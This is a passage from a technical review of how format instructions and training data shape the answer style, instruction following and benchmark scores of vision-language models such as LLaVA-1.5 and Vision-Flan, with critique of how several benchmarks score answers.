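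This was a large effect for a one-sentence format instruction. Later increasing the image resolution from 224 to 336 pixels a side, which lets the model see more detail, raised the MME score by only 23.5 points. The instruction also moved LLaVA from 15.8 points behind InstructBLIP, which scored 1212.8, to 111 points ahead.

The short-answer data made an even larger difference, adding 387.4 points on MME. Liu and colleagues attribute the whole rise from 809.6 to 1323.8 to including VQAv2, but about a quarter of it came with the format instruction. The gain from the data itself may have come from the model learning more about images, learning to reply briefly, or saying "yes" less often.

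The table gives little support to the claim that format instructions protect conversation. If they did, we would expect the MM-Vet score to rise when the instruction was added, but it fell from 27.7 to 26.3. That drop is small and may be noise, since each version has only one score. Liu and colleagues also did not test the format instruction with the language model kept fixed, so their results don't show which of the two suggested causes matters more.

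*Cambrian-1* (2024) offers better support for the diagnosis. It describes an "answer machine phenomenon" in which a model trained on about 7 million items did well on benchmarks but gave curt replies in conversation. Its developers suspected that the data contained too many short answers, and they added format instructions like LLaVA-1.5's to the training questions. They report that conversation improved dramatically while benchmark scores stayed the same, though they support the claim about conversation only with examples.

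The unchanged scores are not surprising, because the Cambrian-1 paper used fuzzy matching, which accepts "Apple" when the reference answer is "(a) Apple".

### Formats that the model had not practised

A model might learn to respond to two or three fixed phrases without learning to follow format instructions in general. Liu and colleagues tested for this with VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about photographs. Some can't be answered because the photograph doesn't show enough. When the researchers told LLaVA-1.5 to respond with "Unanswerable" in such cases, an instruction that wasn't in its training data, its accuracy on these questions rose from 11.1% to 67.8%.

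This is good but incomplete evidence of control. When the researchers changed the instruction, the responses changed as requested. But a model that answered "Unanswerable" to everything would score 100% on these questions, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often LLaVA-1.5 wrongly gave that reply to answerable questions.

The other evidence consists of examples. Within one conversation, LLaVA-1.5 could switch from answering in a word to a sentence to a paragraph. It also put the details on an identity card into JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. The output had the required structure but contained a few errors.

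Much of this ability probably came from the language model, Vicuna, which had already learned from text to follow such requests. After the first training stage, which trains only the connector, the vision-language model had not yet been trained on any visual instructions. When asked about the colour of a man's shirt, it output "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." With the format instruction added, it output "Yellow." In this example, visual instruction tuning only had to preserve the ability.

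The language of the response gives similar evidence. LLaVA-1.5 could answer questions about images in Spanish and Japanese, although all its visual instructions were in English. Liu and colleagues credit this partly to text-only training conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of exchanges with ChatGPT in many languages. The transfer was uneven, and answers in Korean contained errors.

### Format instructions in 2025 and 2026

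Some recent open training data still includes these format instructions. *CRAM* (2026), a study of models that learn a series of tasks, uses LLaVA-1.5's multiple-choice instruction word for word. It also converts questions about scientific figures into four answer formats: the option's letter, the option's full text, a short answer, and yes/no. The image and the underlying answer stay the same, so the model needs the instruction to determine which format to use.

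Other researchers reuse LLaVA-1.5's training set. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) uses it for its LLaVA-1.5 models, and *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) uses it for two models. The second project divides the data into "hard-format" items, such as single words and multiple-choice answers, and "soft-format" conversations, and rewrites only the conversations. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026), a larger project, reuses about 22 million instruction items from its predecessor unchanged, including any format instructions they contain.

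Developers can also balance long and short answers through the training loss. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models for images and video whose training data ranges from one-token multiple-choice answers to captions of more than 4,000 tokens. Long captions can dominate training and make the model worse at short answers. For most tasks, Clark and colleagues therefore multiply the loss on each token by $4/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The total weight of an answer is then $n \times 4/\sqrt{n} = 4\sqrt{n}$, so a 100-token answer counts 10 times as much as a one-token answer instead of 100 times. Video captions get a fixed weight of 0.1 per token. This weighting changes how much the model learns from each kind of answer, but it doesn't indicate which kind a user wants. The first training stage does provide such a cue for captions,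 by conditioning them on length.

Format instructions are also common in testing. *Autoregressive Semantic Visual Reconstruction Helps VLMs Understand Better* (2025) lists test prompts for 14 benchmarks, and most of the prompts use LLaVA-1.5's wording. Using this wording can favour models that were trained on it.

Papers do not all use the same format instructions, however. That list includes a request for a single word or phrase on MME, whereas *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) gives no format instruction for MME, even though it tells models to answer multiple-choice tests with only a letter. Adding a format instruction changed LLaVA's MME score by 126.8 points, so we should be cautious about comparing results from papers that use different prompts.

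## Vision-Flan: response style and visual ability measured apart

LLaVA-1.5 learned from short dataset labels and long GPT-4 responses in a single training stage, so it is hard to tell what each kind of data contributed. *Vision-Flan* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on short labels first and GPT-4 responses second, and tested it after each stage. The first stage produced most of the gains on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, and the second produced most of the gain in the scores a judge model gave to open-ended answers.

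### Two stages of training

Vision-Flan contains 187 tasks from academic datasets, such as reading scanned documents and identifying aircraft manufacturers. Each task has up to 10,000 items, for a total of 1,664,261. Seven graduate students wrote the instructions with two senior researchers. The target responses are often a few words long and rarely more than two sentences.

Xu and colleagues started from a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model that had no visual instruction tuning. They trained it on the 187 tasks to make Vision-Flan Base, then on 1,000 randomly chosen GPT-4 responses from LLaVA to make Vision-Flan Chat. They kept the image encoder fixed throughout.

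| Benchmark | Before tuning | Base (after 187 tasks) | Chat (after 1,000 GPT-4 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 45.0 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| MME | 936.3 | 1537.8 | 1490.6 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 32.4 | 38.5 | 78.3 |
| MM-Vet | not reported | 33.4 | 38.0 |

The first stage raised MMBench by 24.8 points and LLaVA-Bench by only 6.1. The second raised LLaVA-Bench by 39.8 points and slightly lowered MMBench. The original LLaVA fits this pattern. It learned only from GPT-4 responses and scored 70.8 on LLaVA-Bench but 38.7 on MMBench.

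Xu and colleagues conclude that training on GPT-4 responses adds little to what the model can do and mainly changes its answers to a format that people prefer. With more than 1,000 of these responses, the LLaVA-Bench score fell, and the model increasingly answered "yes" when asked about objects that weren't in the image.

### What each benchmark rewards

LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet both use GPT-4 as a judge. In LLaVA-Bench, which Liu and colleagues created to test LLaVA, the judge reads a question, a written description of the image and two responses, one from the model being tested and one from GPT-4, which worked from the description. The judge rates each response from 1 to 10 based on its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The final score is the model's rating as a percentage of GPT-4's. The harder of the benchmark's two versions has only 60 questions, but LLaVA's score on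 it had a standard deviation of 2 points across three runs, so noise can't explain a 40-point gain.

*MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to score the correctness of answers to 218 questions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, by comparing them with reference answers. The grading prompt includes seven worked examples. Two explain a meme about the misleading names of Iceland and Greenland. The shorter explanation gets 0.4, and the longer one, which also covers the meme's joke about trust issues, gets 1.0. Another question has two correct solutions, −1 and −5. The answer "x = −5" gets 0.5, and so does "x = −5 or 5", so adding a wrong solution doesn't lower the score. A judge that follows these examples will tend to give higher scores to answers that cover more, even if they include some mistakes.

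*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) gives no credit for extra detail. It puts each multiple-choice question to the model several times, with the options in a different order each time, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. With four options, random guessing would succeed about once in 256 attempts. If a simple rule can't find the model's choice in its response, GPT-4 matches the response to an option. This leniency matters most for models that format their answers badly. Matching added 23.2 points for one such model, VisualGLM-6B, but only 3.6 for GPT-4V.

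*MME* (2023) is closer to strict scoring. It pairs each image with two questions, one answered by "yes" and one by "no", and tells the model to answer with one of those words. The score for each of the ten perception subtasks is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly. The maximum total is 2,000. Random guessing would score about 750, and a model that always said "yes" would score 500.

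Xu and colleagues checked MME answers by string matching, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better vision. They compared training on about 100,000 items from 10 tasks with training on about the same number from all 187. Using all 187 tasks raised the MME score from 723.9 to 1314.3, but the MMBench score only from 58.3 to 58.8. The lower MME score is worse than guessing, so a large part of the MME gain probably came from something other than better recognition, such as the form of the answers.

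The first stage's gain on MMBench is therefore better evidence of improved visual ability than its gain on MME. Further evidence comes from a test that asked models for all the text in an image. Both Vision-Flan models found much more text than LLaVA-1.5 did, in responses of similar length.

### Why a judge may favour longer answers

Some preference for length is reasonable. One LLaVA-Bench question asks the model to describe a photo in detail, which a one-line answer would fail to do. But the judge considers detail for every question, and a longer answer has more chances to match something in the image description. Xu and colleagues also suspect that training on GPT-4's long responses produces answers that GPT-4 prefers as a judge. They describe LLaVA-Bench as a measure of human preference, although no people rate the responses.

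The strongest evidence in the Vision-Flan paper comes from replacing the language model in Vision-Flan Base with Llama 2 Chat, which had no training on images. The LLaVA-Bench score rose from 38.5 to 69.9, almost level with LLaVA-1.5's 70.7, but MMBench fell from 69.8 to 47.2, and MME fell from 1537.8 to 852.6, which is not far above guessing. A model can evidently do well on LLaVA-Bench even if it is much worse at using the image. However, replacing the language model changes more than the length of the answers. To measure the judge's preference for length alone, researchers would need to give it short and padded versions of the same answer.

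The conclusion about style is convincing for LLaVA-Bench but less so for MM-Vet. The 4.6-point gain on MM-Vet could come from fuller answers earning more partial credit, but fuller answers can also be more correct.

The slightly lower MMBench and MME scores are weak evidence that the second stage harmed the model's vision. When the researchers instead mixed the same 1,000 responses into the first stage, MME fell to 1364.0, although the responses made up only about 0.06% of the data. Such a large drop from so little data would be surprising, so MME scores may vary considerably between training runs.

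### A longer default is not more control

The second stage changed the model's default style, which is how it answers when the user doesn't specify a form. Controllability depends on how much the answer changes to match a form the user requests. Suppose Base averages 5 words when told to be brief and 15 when told to give details, while Chat averages 100 and 110. A judge that likes detail would prefer Chat, but both models add only 10 words when asked for details. Chat would be no easier to steer, and it would be worse for anyone who wanted a short answer. If Chat instead averaged 5 and 110 words, it would be much more controllable.

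To find out which of these happened, researchers could ask both models the same questions about the same images in three ways: with no length instruction, with a request for a brief answer, and with a request for a detailed one. Comparing the models' answers without a length instruction would show how the default style changed. Comparing how much each model's answers differ between the brief and detailed requests would show how control changed. The facts in the answers should also stay the same, as in the paired-instruction test described later.

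*Vision-Flan* doesn't report this comparison, but some of its results provide indirect evidence. When Xu and colleagues trained the model on the 187 tasks first and the 1,000 GPT-4 responses last, it scored 78.3 on LLaVA-Bench. When they mixed the two, it scored 52.7, and mixing in all 158,000 responses raised that only to 63.9. If the model had learned to judge from each request how long its answer should be, we would expect the order of training to matter less. These results suggest that it largely adopted the style it was trained on most recently.

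Chat still scored 1490.6 on MME, where questions include a request to answer "yes" or "no", so it probably didn't treat them as requests for a description. This is only weak evidence of control, because string matching may accept a long answer that begins with "Yes".

LLaVA-Bench divides its questions into conversation, detailed description and complex reasoning, but Xu and colleagues report only the overall score. A much larger gain on detailed description than on conversation would suggest that the model had become better at meeting requests for detail.

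*Cambrian-1* reports that the version of its model trained without format instructions gave curt answers by default but longer ones with additional prompting. Its default style was easy to mistake for a lack of control. The paper doesn't measure how reliably the prompting worked.

### Instruction following without paired instructions

Changing a model's default style can also reveal an existing ability to follow instructions. Hewitt and colleagues showed this for text-only models in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They trained one version of Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses without the instructions and another on the same responses with the instructions, then had a judge model compare their answers. The response-only version won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned model won only 2.4% of the time against the instruction-tuned version.

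The untuned model could already match responses to instructions in most cases. Given an instruction and two good responses, one written for a different instruction, it assigned a higher probability to the right one 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. However, the untuned model gave proper responses too little probability overall to generate them.

Even training on a single task helped. A model trained only to write poems won 22.9% of comparisons, and one trained only on maths word problems won 23.7%. When asked how US states got their names, both answered in ordinary prose. The maths model used its training format mainly for questions that resembled its training problems, though it often added that format's final-answer marker elsewhere. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which replied to almost everything with chess moves and won 2.1% of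 comparisons.

This makes it plausible that Vision-Flan Chat kept giving short answers to questions like those in its first training stage, though the evidence comes from a text-only model working on poems and maths problems, which is a very different case.

Hewitt and colleagues then tried to produce instruction following with no training at all. They multiplied the untuned model's probability for each possible next token by a probability from three hand-written rules:

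$$p(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid c)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid c)}{Z(c)}$$

Here $w$ is the next token, $c$ is the text so far, and $Z(c)$ rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The first rule makes the model more likely to stop as its response gets longer. The second changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, and the third discourages repetition. The model won 24.4% of comparisons with all three rules and 10.4% without the first.

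None of the rules depends on what the user asked for, so the model must have learned to match its answers to requests during its original training. The rules changed its default behaviour enough to reveal that ability. A better default can therefore make a model more useful without teaching it anything new about instructions.

The researchers adjusted the judge's scores for response length, which reduces the problem seen with LLaVA-Bench. But winning a comparison doesn't show that a model can meet a constraint such as a 50-word limit. Llama-2's original training data may also have included instructions. The researchers repeated the response-only experiment with OLMo, a model whose developers had not deliberately included such data, and it won 43.7% of comparisons.

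### Following instructions and looking at the image

Instruction tuning might also teach a model to produce suitable responses without looking carefully at the image. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* that visual instruction tuning emphasises following instructions too much and understanding images too little. The usual loss covers only the response, which a model can sometimes predict from the question alone. For example, if the question is what colour the bananas are, "yellow" is a good guess without the image.

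Their method, L2T, also trains the model to predict the instruction. In the notation used earlier, with image $I$, instruction $x$ and response $y$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(x \mid I) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, I)$$

Predicting which question goes with an image should make the model more likely to use the image. Zhou and colleagues leave common phrases out of the first term, including LLaVA-1.5's instruction to answer with a single word or phrase, because these phrases don't describe the picture. The phrases remain in the input when the model learns to respond.

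With the same training data, L2T raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5's scores on 16 tasks by an average of 5.6% relative to ordinary tuning. The average gain was 0.7% on general visual questions, 5.6% on charts, documents and text in images, and 11.5% on captioning. Most of the captioning gain came from RefCOCO, which requires descriptions of particular image regions. The score there rose from 29.76 to 42.24. Without RefCOCO, the average gain would be about 3.9% for captioning and 3.2% overall. The captioning metric compares a caption's wording with reference captions, so some of the improvement may reflect style.

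Zhou and colleagues also measured the use of images more directly, by comparing the probability of the target response given the real image with its probability given random noise. In a model with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, the difference between the log-probabilities was 9% larger with L2T. For LLaVA-1.5, L2T reduced the hallucination rate on a test graded by GPT-4 from 68% to 53%. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that L2T makes models rely more on the image.

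These results don't show that ordinary tuning improves instruction following at the expense of vision. None of the benchmarks measures instruction following separately, so we can't tell whether or how L2T affected it. Part of the gain may also come from less overfitting. In tests with the small model, L2T had a slightly higher loss than ordinary tuning on responses from the training data, but a lower loss on responses from an unseen dataset.

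## When visual tuning weakens instruction following: the output-format experiment

Developers usually build vision-language models on language models that already follow written instructions, so visual instruction tuning can damage this ability as well as add to it. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2025) compared tuned models with the language models they started from. Tuning on a widely used visual dataset made the models worse at answering in the required format. Adding a small number of examples with format instructions reduced the damage.

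### Four training sets and two language models

The researchers took 5,000 random photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, and had GPT-4V write a caption for each. They also drew 100 format instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. For each caption, GPT-4 wrote a question and an answer that was supposed to obey one of these instructions. For a photograph of a surfer, for example, the answer had to include the words "environment" and "human". GPT-4 then answered the same question without the format instruction. This produced four training sets of 5,000 items each.

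| Training set | What the model receives with the question | Format instruction |
|---|---|---|
| FOVIT | Image | Yes |
| NoFOVIT | Image | No |
| FOIT | Caption | Yes |
| NoFOIT | Caption | No |

Comparing FOVIT with NoFOVIT shows the effect of training with format instructions. The two caption sets show whether that effect depends on images.

The models had the same design as LLaVA-1.5 but used a different language model, either Llama 2-Chat 7B or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both already trained to follow text instructions. Shiono and colleagues trained the connector and the language model on the image sets, and only the language model on the caption sets.

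They also trained each model on a "standard" dataset, LLaVA-Instruct-150K, which contains the GPT-4 responses from the original LLaVA. They found no explicit format instructions in it. LLaVA-1.5's later training mixture has format instructions on most of its items, so we can't tell from these results whether training on that mixture also weakens instruction following.

The researchers checked 100 items from the new FOVIT data by hand. The question and answer matched the image in 95, but the answer followed its format instruction in only 83. Roughly one example in six therefore trained the model to break its instruction, so cleaner data might have worked better.

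### Natural, neutral and reversed labels

To test the models, Shiono and colleagues used verbalizer manipulation, a method from Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*. A verbalizer is a rule that links each category to the word the model must output for it. Suppose a film review reads "lovely and poignant". The instruction can ask for any of three kinds of label:

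- **Natural:** output "positive" for a positive review and "negative" for a negative one. The right answer is "positive".
- **Neutral:** output "foo" for a positive review and "bar" for a negative one. The right answer is "foo".
- **Reversed:** output "negative" for a positive review and "positive" for a negative one. The right answer is "negative". (Both papers call these labels "unnatural".)

A model can do well with natural labels without relying much on the instruction, because it was trained on many positive reviews described as positive. With neutral labels it has to take the words from the instruction, and with reversed labels it also has to go against the association it learned in training. The review stays the same in all three cases, so comparing them is close to a direct test of controllability.

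Reversed labels also make it easier to recognise a model that ignores the instruction. A model that judges every review correctly will score 100% if it always follows the reversed labels and 0% if it never does. A score of 50%, which looks like guessing, could mean that the model followed them half the time.

Li and colleagues found large differences between language models on this test. The best models did about as well with neutral labels as with natural ones, but GPT-4's average was 15.7 points lower with reversed labels. When the instruction simply swapped the usual category names, as in the example above, GPT-4 scored close to 50%. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score above chance, but it still did much worse than with natural labels. The models tested date from early 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the method is still useful.

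Shiono and colleagues used the same nine text classification datasets, which cover tasks such as sentiment, emotion and paraphrase. They used 12 pairs of labels (three natural, six neutral and three reversed), for a total of 89,160 test items.

### Scoring by overlapping words

The researchers scored each response by the words it shared with the required label. They first put everything in lower case, removed punctuation and dropped a few words such as "the" and "answer". If $m$ is the number of shared words, $|P|$ the number of words in the response and $|G|$ the number in the required label, then

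$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the paper's worked example, the required label is "positive" and the model writes "the movie review is positive." Removing "the" leaves four words, one of which matches the label. Precision is 1/4, or 0.25, and recall is 1/1, so F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25, or 0.4. The same response would score zero on exact match.

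The table applies the same calculation to other responses when the required label is "positive".

| Response | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "positive or negative" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "the movie review is positive." | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
| "The sentiment of the movie review is positive" | 0.17 | 1 | 0.29 |
| "negative" | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

Every extra word in a response lowers F1 but not recall, so F1 is closer to strict scoring and recall to lenient scoring. If a model has high recall and low F1, its responses usually contain the right label but add words that the requested format doesn't allow.

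This interpretation fails when a response names both labels. "Positive or negative" gets full recall although it doesn't answer the question, and it gets a higher F1 than a correct answer in a full sentence. "Not positive" also gets full recall when the correct label is "positive". Long responses have more chances to mention both labels, so recall can overstate a wordy model's accuracy.

Another problem is that some labels overlap. In three of the nine datasets, Li and colleagues used pairs such as "entailment" and "not entailment". A model that gives the wrong label from such a pair still gets an F1 of 0.67 because the two labels share a word. If Shiono and colleagues kept these pairs, as they appear to have done, wrong answers get generous credit on about 8% of the natural items and 8% of the reversed ones.

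Both scores also fail to distinguish a model that misjudges a review from one that judges it correctly but uses the wrong label. *ChEF* (2023), an evaluation framework for vision-language models, addresses this by comparing two answers from the same model. It records the model's ordinary answer to a multiple-choice question, then renames the options and checks whether the new answer is the new name of the old one. If the model first chose B and the instruction renames B as "dog", then "dog" gets credit even if B was wrong. Correctness therefore has little influence on this measure of compliance, but a model that picks a different option the second time will appear not to have followed the instruction.

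### What tuning did to the models

After tuning, F1 fell below the original language model's score in every case except Llama 2 trained on captions with format instructions. The models trained on LLaVA-Instruct-150K had marked drops in F1.

One film review shows what the decline could look like. The instruction allowed only the outputs "positive" and "negative". The original Llama 2 replied "positive", as did the versions trained with format instructions. The version trained on LLaVA-Instruct-150K replied "The sentiment of the movie review is positive", which gave the correct sentiment but not in the required format.

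Models tuned with format instructions scored higher than those tuned without them, both with images (FOVIT over NoFOVIT) and without (FOIT over NoFOIT). This suggests that the decline has more to do with the kind of answers in the training data than with adding vision. The training instructions were mostly unlike those in the test. Learning to include certain words or write in lower case seems to have helped the models give a bare label, so they probably learned something more general than a response to one fixed phrase.

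However, the training sets differed in their target answers as well as their instructions. If FOVIT's answers were shorter on average, the models might have learned to be brief by default, which would raise F1 on a test where every correct answer is a word or two. Comparing the lengths of the training answers would help rule this out.

In the most practical experiment, Shiono and colleagues added the 5,000 FOVIT items to LLaVA-Instruct-150K, where they made up about 3% of the mixture. F1 rose for both language models. The table gives recall, averaged over the three kinds of label, and the judge model's score on LLaVA-Bench.

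| Language model | Training data | Recall (%) | LLaVA-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | LLaVA-Instruct-150K | 49.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | With FOVIT added | 59.8 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | LLaVA-Instruct-150K | 66.9 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | With FOVIT added | 67.4 | 49.0 |

The two models seem to have improved in different ways. Llama 3.1's recall hardly changed while its F1 rose, so the gain came mainly from leaving out extra words. Llama 2's recall rose by 9.9 points, so the model also produced the required label more often. Wordiness can't explain that rise, because shorter responses are less likely to include the label by accident.

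The researchers describe the models trained only on LLaVA-Instruct-150K as having low F1 but high recall, and conclude that these models could produce the correct label without following the instruction properly. This is reasonable for Llama 3.1 but less convincing for Llama 2, because a model that picked one of the two labels at random would also have a recall of about 50%. Some of Llama 2's errors must have been wrong labels, not just problems with the words around them.

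The mixture experiment also lacks a control that adds 5,000 NoFOVIT items instead, which would have shown whether the improvement came from the format instructions or from any extra data of this kind.

Shiono and colleagues conclude from LLaVA-Bench that FOVIT did not substantially harm visual understanding. The one-point drop for Llama 2 is within the benchmark's usual noise, but the Vision-Flan results suggest that LLaVA-Bench could miss some harm.

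The instruction-following test contains no images. It shows that visual tuning changed how the models respond to text, which matters to anyone who uses one model for both text and images. The test doesn't measure how often the models would break a format instruction when answering a question about a photograph.

### Learning visual tasks one after another

Experiments that teach a model visual tasks in sequence do test compliance with images. In *SMoLoRA*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5 on six datasets in turn, starting from a version with a trained connector but no visual instruction tuning. They then measured the share of responses that matched each task's format, whether or not the content was right. The model complied 78.35% of the time after the whole sequence, compared with 98.38% when it learned all six tasks together. Because the data was the same, the 20-point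 drop came from training on the tasks in sequence.

The model's accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, changed dramatically along the way.

| Latest training task | Answer it asks for | TextVQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Word or phrase | 49.95 |
| Flickr30k | One-sentence caption | 19.35 |
| ImageNet | Word or phrase naming an object | 0.05 |
| GQA | Word or phrase | 34.74 |
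| VQAv2 | Word or phrase | 50.22 |

The model never trained on TextVQA again, yet its accuracy recovered completely. It probably never lost the ability to read text in images, because it is unlikely to have relearned that from general questions about everyday scenes. More likely, the intervening tasks had changed the kind of answer it gave.

Accuracy was lowest after training on ImageNet, which also asks for a word or phrase, so length wasn't the only problem. *SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a similar experiment. After training on ImageNet, the model answered a TextVQA question with "Maillot", an ImageNet category, when the answer should have been a number. A test that checked only for a short answer would count this response as compliant.

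Chen and colleagues call this kind of failure superficial forgetting, and call a real loss of knowledge essential forgetting. To reduce superficial forgetting, they rewrote 20% of each task's data in other answer styles, such as yes-or-no questions and brief explanations, each with its own format instruction. They then trained a model on eight tasks in sequence. When they trained all of the language model's weights, the rewritten data raised final accuracy on ScienceQA from 2.95% to 74.50%. ScienceQA is multiple-choice, and 2.95% is far worse than guessing, so most of the original failure must have come from answers in the wrong format.

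But answer format doesn't explain all of the losses. In another version of the experiment, they trained only a small set of added weights for each task. Average accuracy over the eight tasks was 70.21% just after the model learned each one, and 41.59% at the end of the sequence. Rewriting the data raised the final figure only to 47.88%. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks raised it further, to 58.57%. Wang and colleagues also found losses that answer length can't explain. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 95.45% to 11.84% after training on GQA, although both tasks ask for a word or phrase. The model may have forgotten the categories or started to give more general names, such as "dog" instead of the breed.

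Wang and colleagues' remedy gives the model several small sets of added weights and chooses among them for each input. Choosing based on the instruction alone raised compliance from 78.35% to 98.38% and the average task score from 46.21 to 71.97. Choosing based on the model's combined image and text features raised them only to 80.12% and 53.49. These results fit the view that much of the lost score was due to answer format. However, the instruction also reveals a lot about the task, so choosing by instruction may have protected task knowledge as well.

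### Studies that found little loss of language ability

Other researchers have found that visual tuning does little harm to the language skills of at least some starting models. In *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning*, Srivastava, Harun and colleagues (2024) applied the LLaVA-1.5 recipe to nine language models and tested them on text before and after. Five got worse and four improved. The table shows the two pairs that match an instruction-tuned model with its untuned counterpart.

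| Starting language model | Already instruction-tuned? | Change in average language score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | No | −2.18 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Yes | +1.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | No | +1.84 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B (based on Llama 2) | Yes | +0.36 |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models forget little or nothing, perhaps because visual instruction data resembles the text instructions they have already seen. The Pythia results support this, but the Llama 2 results show no protective effect, since the untuned version improved more.

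*Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice of language model mattered more than the choice of visual data. LLaVA-1.6 built on Mistral did worse than Mistral on seven of eight language tasks. The versions of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 built on Vicuna matched or beat Vicuna on most tasks, though both got worse at maths. Mistral started with higher scores than Vicuna, so it may have had more to lose. Blending a small proportion of the original Mistral weights back into the tuned model recovered most of the loss and improved scores on three of five visual tasks.

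These results are compatible with Shiono and colleagues' results because the two groups measured different things. Srivastava and colleagues scored accuracy on tasks such as answering science questions and predicting the last word of a passage. A model can keep that knowledge and still write a sentence when the user asks for one word. Llama 2 judged the film review correctly before and after visual tuning, and only its compliance with the requested format changed.

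### Why the starting model decides whether tuning looks like a gain or a loss

Whether visual tuning appears to improve instruction following depends largely on what researchers compare the tuned model with. Shiono and colleagues compared the tuned model with a language model that already followed text instructions well, and tested both on text. Tuning could therefore lower performance much more than it could raise it.

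Wang and colleagues started from a model that had learned to connect images to language but had not learned any visual tasks. It matched the required format only 17.84% of the time. Training on the six tasks in sequence raised this rate by 60 points to 78.35%, which was still 20 points below joint training. With MiniGPT-4, another vision-language model, the rate rose from 0.96% to 58.42%.

The low starting score is surprising because LLaVA-1.5 is built on Vicuna, which had already learned to follow text instructions. Evidently, starting with an instruction-tuned language model doesn't guarantee good compliance once it is connected to an image encoder. The model may still follow instructions on text but fail when the input contains visual tokens. In that case, visual tuning could improve compliance on questions about images while reducing it on text, and a study that tested only one would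 miss the change in the other.

When the language model has had no instruction tuning, visual tuning has to teach it the basics of following instructions. *MLAN* (Tu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) started from untuned versions of Llama. After the connector had learned to match images to text, the models could only answer "yes" to every MME question or "no" to every one, so almost any instruction data would have looked helpful.

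Tu and colleagues then tuned the models on text instructions alone. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average score on five visual benchmarks rose from 42.59 to 46.95, compared with 57.61 after tuning on visual instructions. The text contained no images, so this 4.4-point gain can't come from better visual perception. It may come from better instruction following, more general knowledge or both. For the 8-billion-parameter model, text instructions alone raised the average by 2.9 points, compared with 5.2 for visual instructions. The gain from text alone might not appear in a study that started from an instruction-tuned language model, because the model would already have it.

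The starting model also affects how much a model forgets during later training. *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trained BLIP-2 and its instruction-tuned successor, InstructBLIP, on the same four tasks in sequence. On average, BLIP-2 lost 41.94 points on the earlier tasks and InstructBLIP lost 23.94. Most of the difference came from captioning, where BLIP-2 ended at 33.43 and InstructBLIP at 79.91.

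He et al. suggest that without broad instruction tuning, a model just fits the answers of one dataset at a time. In another training sequence that began with BLIP-2, the model wrote shorter captions after training on short-answer questions. It described words on objects that had none after training on captions that mention written text. Its captions were otherwise still roughly correct. However, InstructBLIP had already trained on other captioning datasets, so its advantage may come partly from extra captioning practice and not only from a better general ability to follow instructions.

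## MM-IFEngine: training and testing on explicit constraints

Shiono and colleagues found that a few thousand examples with format instructions made vision-language models more compliant, but they tested this only on text, with answers of a word or two. Users often ask for several things at once, such as a caption that has fewer than 30 words, uses the present tense and doesn't mention anyone's gender. *MM-IFEngine* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, ICCV 2025) provides training data and a test for requests like this. Two earlier benchmarks, IFEval for text and MIA-Bench for images, had covered parts of the problem.

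### Earlier tests of constraints

IFEval uses only verifiable constraints. According to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), it has 25 templates, such as a minimum length or a keyword that must appear several times, and a short program checks each one. The strict score is computed on the response as written. The loose score is computed after removing features that might cause a needless failure, such as an opening line ("Here is your answer:") or bold type. Both scores measure only compliance, so a false answer that meets the constraints gets full credit.

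*MIA-Bench* (Qian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) has 400 images, each with an instruction made up of several parts. GPT-4o grades each part separately, and the parts are worth 10 points in total. In one example, GPT-4o was also the model being tested and had to write from a dog's viewpoint. It got 2 of the 4 points for viewpoint because it mentioned a car that the dog could not have seen without turning around. It got full marks for the other three parts, for a total of 8.

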